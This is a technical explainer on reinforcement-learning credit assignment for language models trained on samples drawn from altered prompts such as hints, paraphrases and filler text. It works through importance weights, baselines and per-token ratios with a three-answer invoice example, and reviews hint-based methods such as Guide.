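# Credit assignment when exploration samples answer a different request than the user's

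## Why training samples are drawn from a changed prompt

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which behaviour a reward should strengthen. Usually only one request is involved. The model responds to it, a checker scores the response, and the training program makes that response more or less probable for that request. Several training methods published since 2025 deliberately change the request before the model responds. They add a hint to a mathematics problem, reword an instruction to a robot, or distort the picture that accompanies a question, because the model then produces responses that it would almost never produce for the original request. Users will send only the original request, so the trainer has to choose which request to score the response on and which request the model should learn to connect it with.

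### From a reward to an update

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Reinforcement learning therefore treats the model as a *policy*, which is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y given a prompt x. The same notation covers image generators, whose response is a picture, and robots, whose response is a sequence of movements. A *sample* is one random draw from the policy, and the *reward* is a number that measures how good the sample is. On mathematics and programming problems, an automatic check usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and 0 for anything else.

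A reward means little by itself. A model that already solves a problem 95 times in 100 has hardly anything to learn from one more success. So trainers subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the model usually gets on that prompt, and call the difference the *advantage*, A. The policy-gradient update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

A · ∇ log π(y|x),

averaged over the samples. Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the (log) probability of y fastest. A positive advantage moves the model that way, a negative one moves it the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves it where it was.

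The formula depends on the prompt x, so an update makes a response more probable after that particular prompt, though shared parameters may also change its probability after similar prompts. The average equals the true gradient of the expected reward only if the samples come from π(·|x) itself. A sample from any other distribution is *off-policy*. To get the right average, a trainer has to multiply that sample's term by an importance weight, which is the sample's probability under π(·|x) divided by its probability under the distribution it was drawn from.

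Most methods that change prompts build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, takes its baseline from a second model that has to learn to predict rewards. GRPO, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains, does without the second model and compares responses to the same prompt with one another. The cycle, which Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set out in a survey of the field, comes down to four steps:

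1. Draw a group of G responses to one prompt. G is often 8.
2. Compute the reward of each response.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and, in the standard version, divide by the group's standard deviation. The results are the advantages.
4. Raise the probability of the responses with positive advantages and lower that of the rest.

Suppose one attempt in eight is right. The mean reward is 0.125, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these to about 2.65 and −0.38. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits this division because it makes the advantage of a rare success grow without limit as successes get rarer.

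### Groups that give no update

If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model stays as it was. The same happens if all eight succeed. Either way the result is a *zero-advantage group*. When each sample succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a usable, mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

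For G = 8, a success rate of 20% gives a usable group about 83% of the time, while a success rate of 1% gives one about 8% of the time. At rates that low, the formula gives approximately G times p.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a defect of small samples. At p = 1%, the expected reward has a nonzero gradient, which a large enough group would reveal but a group of eight usually does not. At p = 0 there is no gradient, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no way of choosing which prompts to sample can create one.

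Such groups are common. In a household task for language agents, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that around 40% of the training batch had zero advantage. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts. Liao and colleagues trained a model on 4,500 problems it had never solved in earlier training, with 32 samples per problem. Without hints, its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell during training, which they attributed to overfitting on the few problems it could solve.

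One remedy is to draw more samples, but the compute required grows quickly. At a success rate of 0.1%, a trainer needs about 700 samples for an even chance of seeing at least one success. Sampling is already the slow part of training. Gholipour and colleagues collected measurements in which it took from roughly 70% to over 90% of the time of a training step, although in their own tests it took 49% and 58%.

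### Why extra randomness often repeats the same failure

Eight samples are also less varied than one might expect. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines one group in which all eight attempts at a programming-style problem failed. Four used their whole length allowance without running any code, and a fifth ran out after a single failed call. The other three ran code until the last permitted turn and settled on the same kind of faulty algorithm. A ninth sample would probably have failed in one of these two ways.

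The easy way to vary the output is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the next-token probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that this does little at the start of a response. For one 7-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems, the most likely opening token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely 0.000013. Yet when they forced the model to open with the twentieth, it got 85.4% of the answers right, against 87.7% with the most likely one. Ordinary sampling therefore almost never reached some good responses. A temperature of 2.0 raised the twentieth token's probability to about 0.0018, which gives a group of eight responses a 1.4% chance of including one that opens with it.

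A higher temperature also evens out the probabilities at every later choice, including steps where one mistake ruins the calculation. Long solutions suffer most because, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) stresses, the chance of a fully correct chain shrinks exponentially with its length. If a higher temperature cut the reliability of each step from 99% to 97%, the chance of getting 100 steps right would drop from 37% to 5%.

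*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) measures how much a change of instruction adds. The experiment took four more samples from a small model on each of 1,833 programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 tries. Plain sampling solved 42 of the problems, and sampling at a raised temperature solved 60. When the model first listed different approaches and then received one of them as a hidden instruction for each sample, it solved 155. The comparison slightly favours the instructions because the extra call that produced the list did not count towards the budget. The selection of problems also put plain sampling at a disadvantage, but a trainer wants help with the problems on which plain sampling fails.

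Raising the sampling temperature works in some cases. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 65.6% of problems at least once in eight attempts at a temperature of 0 and 79.4% at a temperature of 2, while the accuracy of its single responses fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. At a temperature of 1.5, however, 696 of 960 responses from another model, Kimi K3, ran on until they hit the length limit.

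A prompt affects the whole response, because the model conditions every token or movement on it. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that was told to "close the microwave". The arm picked up a mug, carried it towards the microwave and stalled, as if it were carrying out a task from its earlier training in which a mug goes inside. Adding random noise to the movements mostly produces other ways of handling the mug, but given the prompt "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the model pushed the door and sometimes closed it, with no change to its parameters.

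Even meaningless text can have such an effect. In *Nonsense Helps*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 352 mathematics questions on which a small model had failed eight times. They then drew eight new samples per question with the plain prompt, eight with the plain prompt at double the temperature, and eight with pseudo-Latin filler before the prompt. With the filler, the model solved 50 questions that it solved in neither of the other two conditions. Some of these successes must be luck, since any new set of eight samples on such hard questions will solve a few that another set misses.

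A trainer has to choose the change to the prompt with some care, because not every change beats ordinary sampling. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tested typing errors and unusual ways of splitting the prompt into tokens, and plain temperature sampling solved more problems than either on three programming and arithmetic benchmarks.

### The kinds of change

The changed prompts in use, here *exploration prompts* (x′), fall into six kinds.

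- A hint gives away something about the solution. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast "try factoring the left-hand side", which the model might have thought of, with a hint that writes out the factored expression and so does the decisive step for it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the opening part of a reference solution.
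- A paraphrase asks for the same thing in other words, as with the microwave door.
- A behavioural instruction prescribes a way of going about the task. The hidden approaches of Gurung and colleagues belong here.
- A nonsense prefix adds text with no bearing on the task. Huang and colleagues assemble theirs at random from 63 Latin words.
- A distorted image replaces the picture in a question about a picture. *NoisyRollout* (2025) mixes responses to the clean and the distorted picture in one group and reduces the distortion as training proceeds. *NoisyGRPO* (2025) picks the amount of noise at random, up to a level at which the picture is practically gone.
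- Embedding noise leaves the words alone and disturbs the vectors into which the model converts them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, do this for image generators, with strong noise while the overall composition forms and weaker noise while the details do. *From Noise to Diversity* appends random vectors to the input of a language model.

These changes alter the user's request to very different degrees. Filler text leaves the question intact, but if a picture is so noisy that its content is lost, a model can answer a question about it correctly only by guessing or by using clues in the question's wording.

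### Three choices that ordinary training merges into one

Each training sample is generated from a prompt. It is rewarded according to a request, called the *graded request*, and the update raises or lowers the probability of the response after a prompt called the *credited prompt*. In ordinary training, all three are the user's prompt, x. When the sample is generated from an exploration prompt instead, they can differ.

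Suppose a customer orders a dessert without nuts (x). The head cook passes the order to an apprentice and adds "think of fruit" (x′). The apprentice bakes pears, which please the customer, and writes the recipe in a notebook. The credited prompt corresponds to the heading the apprentice writes the recipe under.

| Position | Sample comes from | Graded request | Credited prompt | In the notebook |
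|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | x | x | x | No tip; the pears go under "dessert without nuts" |
| Credit the user's prompt, with an importance weight | x′ | x | x, times π(y\|x)/π(y\|x′) | Same heading, but a faint entry, as the idea rarely comes without the tip |
| Credit the user's prompt without a weight | x′ | x | x | Same heading, at full strength |
| Credit the exploration prompt | x′ | x | x′ | Under "dessert without nuts, think of fruit" |
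| Credit both prompts | x′ | x | x and x′ | Under both headings |
| Relabel the sample | x′ | a request the sample fulfils | that same request | The apprentice added almonds, so the order failed; the recipe goes under "pears with almonds" |

Deciding how to grade a sample is often the easier decision. Jiang and colleagues base the reward only on the task, so a robot that opens the drawer earns 1 whether its prompt was "open the drawer" or "pull the handle toward you". Liao and colleagues also leave the reward unchanged when they add a hint. Problems arise when the change to the prompt alters what a good response would be. Suppose a trainer adds "in French" to a request for a short poem to get more varied samples. If the trainer grades the result as a French poem and then credits it to the original request, the model will learn to write French for people who never asked for it.

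The methods differ in which prompt they credit. Huang and colleagues credit the user's prompt, x, and weight the sample. *NoisyRollout* conditions its update on the clean picture only. Liao and colleagues and Xia and colleagues credit the prompt with the hint in it, and Jiang and colleagues credit both prompts. The deployed model receives only x, so what it learns under the changed prompt, x′, helps users only to the extent that it transfers to x. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that this transfer may be limited, because updates from hinted samples can favour solving problems with the hint over solving them without it.

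## What each crediting rule teaches, in a three-answer example

With only three possible answers, every update is easy to work out exactly. Suppose a user sends an invoice with prices in dollars and asks for the total in euros (x). The model usually gets the sum wrong, so the trainer adds "work out the total in dollars" (x′). This improves the arithmetic, but half of the responses now stop at the dollar figure. The probabilities in the table are made up.

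| Answer | Under x | Under x′ | Weight π(y\|x)/π(y\|x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct total in euros | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1/6 |
| B: correct total in dollars | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C: wrong total | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |

Answer A satisfies the user's request, B satisfies the request in the added words, and C satisfies neither. When answers are graded against the user's request, A earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the expected reward is 0.05 under x and 0.30 under x′. Eight samples include at least one A 34% of the time under x and 94% under x′, which is why the trainer uses x′.

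### Deriving the importance weight

The trainer wants an average over responses to x but only has responses to x′. Let f(y) be the quantity to average, for instance the reward of y, or that reward multiplied by ∇ log π(y|x). Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y|x′) changes nothing:

Σ π(y|x) · f(y) = Σ π(y|x′) · [π(y|x) / π(y|x′)] · f(y).

The left side is the average the trainer wants. The right side is an average over samples from x′, with each f(y) multiplied by the ratio in brackets, which is the importance weight w(y). Because the two sides are equal, the weighted average is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value is exactly right, even for a single sample. In the example, only A earns anything, and its probability under x′ (0.30) times its weight (1/6) gives 0.05, the success rate under x.

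Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) used the same identity in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* to evaluate one policy from data that another policy had generated. Calculating the weight takes little compute for a language model. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the model needs only one pass to score an existing response, which is usually much faster than generating one.

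The cancellation works only if π(y|x′) is above zero. If x′ never produces A, no number of samples will show that A is worth anything. Under the exact *support condition* in Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018), the sampling distribution must give y some probability wherever π(y|x) · f(y) is not zero. Precup and colleagues use a stronger condition, that the sampling policy give every action some probability in every state, which makes the weights valid for any f.

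A language model meets even the stricter condition in theory, because it gives every token some probability, unless the sampling software discards the least likely tokens. But the estimate can still be wrong for most groups of samples. If A had a probability of 0.0001 under x′, its weight would be 500 and the weighted average would still be 0.05, but only about one group of eight in 1,250 would contain an A. The estimated success rate from every other group would be zero.

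### Why heavy weights can be harmless

The weighted reward has the right average, and it also varies less from sample to sample. Under x the reward has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Under x′ the weighted reward has a variance of 0.30 × (1/6)² − 0.05² ≈ 0.0058, about eight times less. To estimate the success rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a trainer would need 1,900 samples from x but 233 from x′. The variance of the gradient estimate falls by the same factor, because in this example each sample contributes its weighted reward times one fixed direction.

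Owen explains why this happens. The best sampling distribution for estimating an average draws each y in proportion to π(y|x) · |f(y)|. In the example, it would always draw A, with a weight of 0.05, and a single sample would give the exact average. The exploration prompt moves sampling closer to this distribution.

The weights on their own look much worse. Their mean is 1, as it always is when the support condition holds, but their variance is 3.06. The mean of their squares is 4.06, and C alone contributes 4.05 of that. A standard diagnostic, the *effective sample size*, divides the number of samples by 1 plus the variance of the weights, so eight samples from x′ count as about two.

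Both assessments are correct, but they concern different averages. C has a weight of 4.5 but a reward of 0, so its weight doesn't affect the average reward. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) criticize the usual formula for effective sample size because it ignores f, the function being averaged, even though the same weighted samples can work well for one average and very badly for another. In the invoice example, one sample from x′ is as useful as eight from x for estimating how often the model gives answer A. For estimating how often it gives answer C, the variance is 3.24 under x′ and 0.09 under x, so it takes 36 samples from x′ to match one from x.

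The weight on C does matter if the trainer divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples. Precup and colleagues describe this variant as biased but often faster and more stable in practice. In the example, 17% of groups of eight contain no C. If such a group has three As and five Bs, the ordinary weighted average is 0.0625, close to the truth, while the variant gives 0.5, ten times the true value. By Owen's approximation, the variant's variance over many samples is about 0.018 per sample, which is three times that of the ordinary weighted average but well below the 0.0475 for sampling from x.

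### What each rule does to the three answers

A model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose that x has three logits of its own, one for each answer. The direction ∇ log π(y|x) is then 1 − π(y|x) for the logit of y and −π(k|x) for every other logit k. For A this gives (0.95, −0.05, −0.90). The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.05 times that, or (0.0475, −0.0025, −0.045).

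The table compares it with what the other rules produce on average, always crediting x.

| Sampling and grading | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x, graded on x | +0.0475 | −0.0025 | −0.045 |
| From x′ with the weight, graded on x | +0.0475 | −0.0025 | −0.045 |
| From x′, no weight, no baseline, graded on x | +0.285 | −0.015 | −0.27 |
| From x′, no weight, baseline 0.30, graded on x | +0.21 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
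| From x′, no weight, no baseline, graded on x′ | −0.025 | +0.475 | −0.45 |

Without a weight or a baseline, the update points in the true direction but is six times as long, because x′ succeeds six times as often. One step at a learning rate of 1 takes A from 5% to 8.3%, against 5.4% with the weight. On a single prompt, this is equivalent to a higher learning rate. In a batch, it also changes how much each prompt counts, because each prompt's update is multiplied by its success rate under x′ divided by its rate under the user's prompt. A problem on which x′ raises success from 50% to 60% gets a multiplier of 1.2, while the invoice gets 6, so training is dominated by the problems where x′ helped most.

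Grading on x′ while crediting x teaches the model to answer in dollars when the user asked for euros. Adding the importance weight shrinks the update to (−0.0025, +0.0475, −0.045), but this still raises B's logit because the weight corrects the sampling and leaves the reward unchanged. A baseline makes the result worse for the user. With a baseline of 0.50, the average reward for dollar answers under x′, the unweighted update is (−0.15, +0.25, −0.10), which lowers the euro answer's logit more than the wrong total's.

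If the trainer grades on x but credits x′, the update changes the logits of x′ but not those of x, because this example allows no transfer between the prompts.

### Why the baseline stops being harmless

Trainers subtract a baseline because in ordinary training it reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Probabilities sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over samples from x is zero, and subtracting a constant b from every reward changes the average gradient by b times zero. Han and Hu show that the same holds for samples from elsewhere if they carry their full weights. The group mean that GRPO-style methods use includes the sample's own reward, but this only scales the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight.

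Without weights, the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over samples from x′ is the difference between the two distributions:

π(·|x′) − π(·|x) = (0.25, 0.45, −0.70).

The model would move in this direction if it simply imitated its responses to x′. Subtracting a baseline of 0.30 from the rewards therefore subtracts 0.30 times this direction, or (0.075, 0.135, −0.21), from the update. The update changes from (0.285, −0.015, −0.27) to (0.21, −0.15, −0.06).

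Each entry of the new update equals π(y|x′) times (the reward of y minus 0.30), so it does not depend on the probabilities under x. This is the correct gradient for the logits of x′, applied to the logits of x. It lowers B most, because B makes up most of the failures under x′, and lowers C only slightly, although users would see B 5% of the time and C 90% of the time. The update still helps. Its direction is about 41 degrees from the true one, and a step at a learning rate of 1 raises A from 5% to 6.5%.

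When the baseline is above 0.386, the update raises the logit of C, the model's most common mistake, only because C is rarer under x′ than under x. At a baseline of 0.50, the update is (+0.16, −0.24, +0.08). *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) treats the baseline of an off-policy update as a setting to tune because a low baseline emphasises successes and a high one penalises failures. When the samples come from a changed prompt, the penalised failures are the ones typical of that prompt.

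The problem returns when a trainer alters the weights, for instance by capping large ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the extra term that a baseline then adds, which involves only the responses whose weights exceed the cap. In the invoice example, a cap of 1 affects only C. With no baseline, the update stays exact because C's reward is zero. With a baseline of 0.30, the update becomes (0.037, −0.013, −0.024), which pushes against C about half as hard as it should. A baseline also requires the stricter support condition, because it gives failures a nonzero value. If x′ never produced C, the weighted reward of A would still be right, but the baseline's contributions would no longer cancel.

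### Two ways of being right

So far, leaving out both the weight and the baseline has changed only the length of the update, because A is a single answer. In general, the unweighted update keeps the true direction if x′ changes how often the model succeeds without changing which successes it produces, but hints tend to change both.

We can split A into two kinds of response. In A1, the model converts the prices and adds them up, using only the invoice. In A2, it writes "as instructed, I start from the total in dollars" and continues from there. Both end in the correct figure in euros, so both receive a reward of 1. A1 has probability 0.04 under x and 0.05 under x′, while A2 has probability 0.01 under x and 0.25 under x′.

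| Update, graded on x and credited to x | A1 | A2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient, or weighted samples from x′ | +0.038 | +0.0095 | 4 to 1 for A1 |
| No weight, no baseline | +0.038 | +0.247 | 6.5 to 1 for A2 |
| No weight, baseline 0.30 | +0.035 | +0.175 | 5 to 1 for A2 |

The push on A1 is the same with and without the weight. All the extra push toward success in the unweighted update goes to A2, which refers to an instruction the user never gave. The weights prevent this because A2's weight is only 0.04, compared with 0.8 for A1.

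They also lose some of their advantage here. The earlier weight of 1/6 for A was an average of these two unequal weights, and the difference between them adds noise. The variance of the weighted reward rises from 0.0058 to 0.030, so sampling from x′ is now only 1.6 times better than sampling from x. A real trainer always works at this finer level because it computes weights for complete responses. The average weight of a success is the success rate under x divided by the success rate under x′, here 0.05/0.30, however the answers are divided, but the division affects how much individual weights differ from that average.

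Suppose training went on for a long time while the responses to x′ stayed as they are. Without a weight or a baseline, the logits would stop moving only when the model gave A1 one time in six and A2 five times in six, which are their shares among the successes under x′. The model would then have learned to imitate its successful responses to x′. With the baseline of 0.30, the logit of A2 would keep rising five times as fast as that of A1, and the probability of A2 would approach 1.

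Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove a general result of this type in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They call an update *consistent* if it leaves the best possible policy unchanged, which is a weaker requirement than being unbiased everywhere. For plain reward maximisation, they show that a consistent update must, at that policy, apply the full importance ratio, up to a constant for each prompt, to every response whose reward differs from the baseline. In the example, equal weights on A1 and A2 meet this condition without a baseline only if the best policy divides its answers between them one to five. With a baseline of 0.30, they fail because the rewards of B and C then differ from the baseline, so both would need a weight of zero.

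Cao and colleagues also find a way to avoid the weights, using *KL regularisation*. This subtracts β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward to penalise responses that have become more probable than in a reference model, π_ref. Under the best policy for this penalised reward, every response has the same penalised reward. Using the mean penalised reward as the baseline therefore makes every advantage zero, whatever distribution the samples came from.

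In the invoice example, with the model's original responses to x as the reference and β at 0.5, the best policy is about (0.28, 0.04, 0.68), and all three answers have a penalised reward of 0.139. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives A 99.9% of the time. Since A1 and A2 earn the same reward, they keep their original four-to-one proportion, even though every sample comes from x′. This protection requires the trainer to compute the penalty under x, and x′ to produce every kind of response often enough for the samples to cover it. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for a finite number of samples assumes such coverage.

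### How small differences add up over a long response

The importance weight of a response is the product of its per-token ratios, so the squared weight is the product of the squared ratios. If the squared ratio averages m at every token, whatever tokens came before, then the squared weight of a T-token response averages m^T, and the effective sample size is the number of samples divided by m^T.

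Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at every step, with odds of 50 to 50 under x and 55 to 45 under x′. The squared ratio then averages 1.01 per token. Over 200 tokens the average grows to about 7, so eight samples count as roughly one. If x′ moves the odds to 61 to 39, the average is about 1.051 per token and about 20,000 over 200 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and at 2,000 tokens even the 55-to-45 case gives more than 400 million. Cao and colleagues call the weights impractical for training language models because of this exponential growth.

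Jiang and colleagues express the average squared weight as exp(D₂), where D₂ is the order-2 Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For the three answers, D₂ is 1.4. They also compared their robot model's behaviour under the task's own prompt with its behaviour under their exploration prompts. Before training, the log ratio averaged about −1.2 per action (standard error 0.6). Ten such actions would give a typical weight of about 0.000006. The mismatch shrank during training, and after 120 steps the log ratio averaged about −0.3 per action.

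The variance may overstate the difficulty, because a few huge, rare weights can dominate it. Owen reports a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that uses a less sensitive measure of error. By their criterion, the number of samples needed for a typical f is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio for responses to x. For small differences, the KL divergence per token is about half of m − 1. For a 200-token response, the 55-to-45 case then needs about 3 samples, which a group of eight can supply. The 61-to-39 case needs about 140, which is far fewer than 20,000 but still more than an ordinary group contains.

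As in the three-answer example, a favourable f can give better results than we would expect from these figures, because a failure's weight does no harm when its reward is zero and there is no baseline. But length also affects the successes. Their average weight is still the ratio of the two success rates, but when responses are long, a few successes may account for nearly all of the total weight. A group of eight will usually include none of those few, so the update will be far too small.

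### One weight per response or one per token

Instead of the product, most training programs give each token its own ratio, π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)/π(yₜ|x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁), and apply it only to that token's part of the gradient. These ratios stay moderate even in long responses. But *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that each ratio corrects only the choice of its token given the text so far. The sampling policy still wrote that text, and the value of the choice still depends on how the sampling policy would continue.

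Both errors appear if the invoice answers have two tokens. Suppose A and B both open with "In dollars" and C opens differently. After "In dollars", the model either converts the total (A) or stops (B). Under x, the model opens with "In dollars" 10% of the time, and it converts the total in half of those cases. Under x′, it opens that way 80% of the time and converts the total in 37.5% of those cases. These rates reproduce the probabilities in the first table.

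| | Ratio for the opening | Ratio for the next token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 1.33 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With the whole-response weight, successes push up both of A's tokens with a strength of 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.05. With token weights, the strength is 0.30 × 0.125 = 0.0375 for the opening and 0.30 × 1.33 = 0.40 for the conversion. The push on the conversion is eight times too strong because the model reaches "In dollars" eight times as often under x′ and nothing corrects for it. The push on the opening is slightly too weak because it reflects how often the model converts under x′ (37.5%) instead of under x (50%).

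The table also illustrates an objection to token weights from *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025). A and B share an opening, so token weights give that opening the same ratio in both. Whole-response weights differ between A and B at every token, as they should when the reward depends on the complete response.

Precup and colleagues proposed a compromise, the *per-decision* weight, which resembles token weights but works differently. It multiplies a reward by the ratios of all the actions before it and leaves out later actions, which cannot have affected that reward. They prove that this is still unbiased. The product is shorter when rewards arrive along the way. In a mathematics problem with one reward at the end, every token comes before the reward, so the per-decision weight equals the whole-response weight.

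Token weights can be justified when the two distributions are close. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) write each ratio as 1 + δ and multiply the ratios together. If every δ is tiny, the product is nearly 1 plus the sum of the δs, and the token-weighted gradient is nearly the true one. They intended this approximation for a model that has changed slightly since it produced the samples, or for two programs that compute its probabilities slightly differently. Changing the prompt can easily make the δs too large for the approximation to hold. For A, it gives a weight of 0.46, but the true weight is 0.17. For B, it gives −0.075, even though a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

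*FlashREINFORCE* bounds the error using the gap between the two policies at each token, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next tokens. The error is at most twice the largest advantage times the square of the sum of these gaps. In the 55-to-45 case, the gap is 0.05 at each of 200 tokens, so the gaps sum to 10 and the bound is 200 times the largest advantage. That is too large to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1, though the true error may be much smaller.

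In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) sample responses with a hint and train the model to produce them without it. To avoid biasing the gradient, they use a ratio with the hint in the denominator only, as the derivation requires, but they apply it token by token. Han and Hu's analysis implies that such a gradient, even before any clipping, is unbiased for a substitute objective, which measures how well the model would choose each next token without the hint if it wrote everything before and after that token with the hint.

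## Credit the user's prompt, with an importance weight

Nath and colleagues treat hinted responses as off-policy data, even though the same parameters produced them, because users will send the prompt without the hint. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) makes this more formal by counting the hint as part of the policy, so the model with a hint and the model alone are different policies. Importance weights are the standard way to improve one policy with samples from another.

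The rule is also practical to apply. The weight's denominator is the probability each token had when it was sampled, which the trainer can know when only the prompt changes, because its own model wrote the response. That probability is often missing when samples come from elsewhere. *ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) begins some responses with part of a teacher model's solution and sets the denominator to 1 for every token of that part, as if the teacher could have written nothing else. Since the weight only compares two probabilities, the same formula also covers hints, filler text and distorted pictures. Liao and colleagues avoid the weight by sampling and updating under the hint, but their updates then apply to a prompt that users never send.

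### Hints after eight failures

Nath and colleagues' method, Guide, adds hints only where ordinary training learns nothing:

1. The model writes eight responses to the plain prompt.
2. If all eight fail, the model writes eight more with a hint after the problem.
3. The trainer computes advantages over all the responses to that problem.
4. The update raises or lowers the probability of each response after the plain prompt. Each token's ratio has the plain prompt in the numerator and, in the denominator, the prompt that actually produced the response.

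Suppose four of the eight hinted responses succeed. The group of sixteen then has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. The update also makes the eight plain failures less probable, although they would have given no update on their own.

Nath and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters using ordinary GRPO. Most of the newly solved problems were ones the model could already solve at least once in 16 attempts before training. Training mainly made occasional successes reliable, so they developed this method to produce occasional successes on more problems.

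OpenAI's GPT-4o used human solutions to write three to five hints per problem, in increasing order of directness, with instructions not to reveal key steps. In one geometry problem, the three corners of a right-angled triangle move in turn, each parallel to the opposite side. The model assumed that the new triangle had the same shape as the old one and answered 4/5. Given a hint that such movements leave the area unchanged, it found the correct answer, 12. The prompt also included instructions to start from scratch and not to mention the hint, as a precaution against responses like the invoice answer that began "as instructed".

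### The gain in theory

Nath and colleagues prove that one small update with Guide improves the plain-prompt success rate more than one with GRPO does. If the model solves a problem with probability p, GRPO's expected gain is η · A · p², where η is the step size and A the advantage. Guide adds

η · (1 − p)^k · Ã · p,

where k is the number of plain attempts and Ã the average advantage of the hinted responses. The factor (1 − p)^k is the probability that all the plain attempts fail, which is when Guide brings in hints. The table sets k to 8 and both advantages to 1, and leaves out the step size.

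| Success rate p | GRPO's gain | Guide's extra gain | Extra gain relative to GRPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.00099 | 992 times |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0092 | 92 times |
| 11% | 0.012 | 0.043 | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0020 | 0.008 times |

The extra gain is largest in absolute terms at a success rate of one in nine, but it keeps growing relative to GRPO's gain as problems get harder. It vanishes at p = 0, and Nath and colleagues list a nonzero success rate under the plain prompt among the conditions for a benefit.

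The condition on Ã is easy to meet. After eight failures without a hint, a single success with a hint raises the average reward of the hinted responses above that of the whole group.

However, the proof has a gap because it defines the importance weight but omits it from the update used to derive the gain. Successes under the hint have an average weight of p, the success rate without the hint, divided by the success rate with it. If the hint raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 40%, the average weight is 1/40, so restoring it makes the hinted successes' contribution 40 times smaller. With advantages held fixed, that contribution then equals what eight more plain samples would add on average.

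An unbiased weight can make the update steadier, because eight hinted samples of this problem include at least one success 98% of the time, while eight plain samples do so only 8% of the time. But the weight doesn't change the average update, whereas the theorem guarantees a larger step.

According to a second result in the same appendix, hinting only after failure is at least as good as always hinting. But subtracting its two formulas gives the opposite if hinted responses have a positive average advantage on problems the model sometimes solves without help. The support for hinting only after failure therefore comes from the experiments.

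### The gain in practice

Nath and colleagues trained models on 93,700 mathematics problems and tested them, without hints, on seven benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of single responses in percent. The first average weights every benchmark equally, and the second weights every problem equally.

| Model and maximum length | GRPO, by benchmark | Guide, by benchmark | GRPO, by problem | Guide, by problem |
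|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 49.34 | 51.03 | 69.59 | 70.66 |
| 7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 49.29 | 49.58 | 69.89 | 71.15 |
| 32 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 52.87 | 56.26 | 74.47 | 76.36 |

Guide's gains are steadier when averaged by problem, at 1.1 to 1.9 points, than when averaged by benchmark. The benchmark averages depend heavily on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Guide led on it by 4 points in the first comparison, trailed by 10 in the second, and led by 12.7 in the third. In the first comparison, Guide also solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts (70.15% against 67.06%, averaged by benchmark). GRPO drew only eight responses per problem, even when all of them failed, so some of Guide's lead may come from its additional samples.

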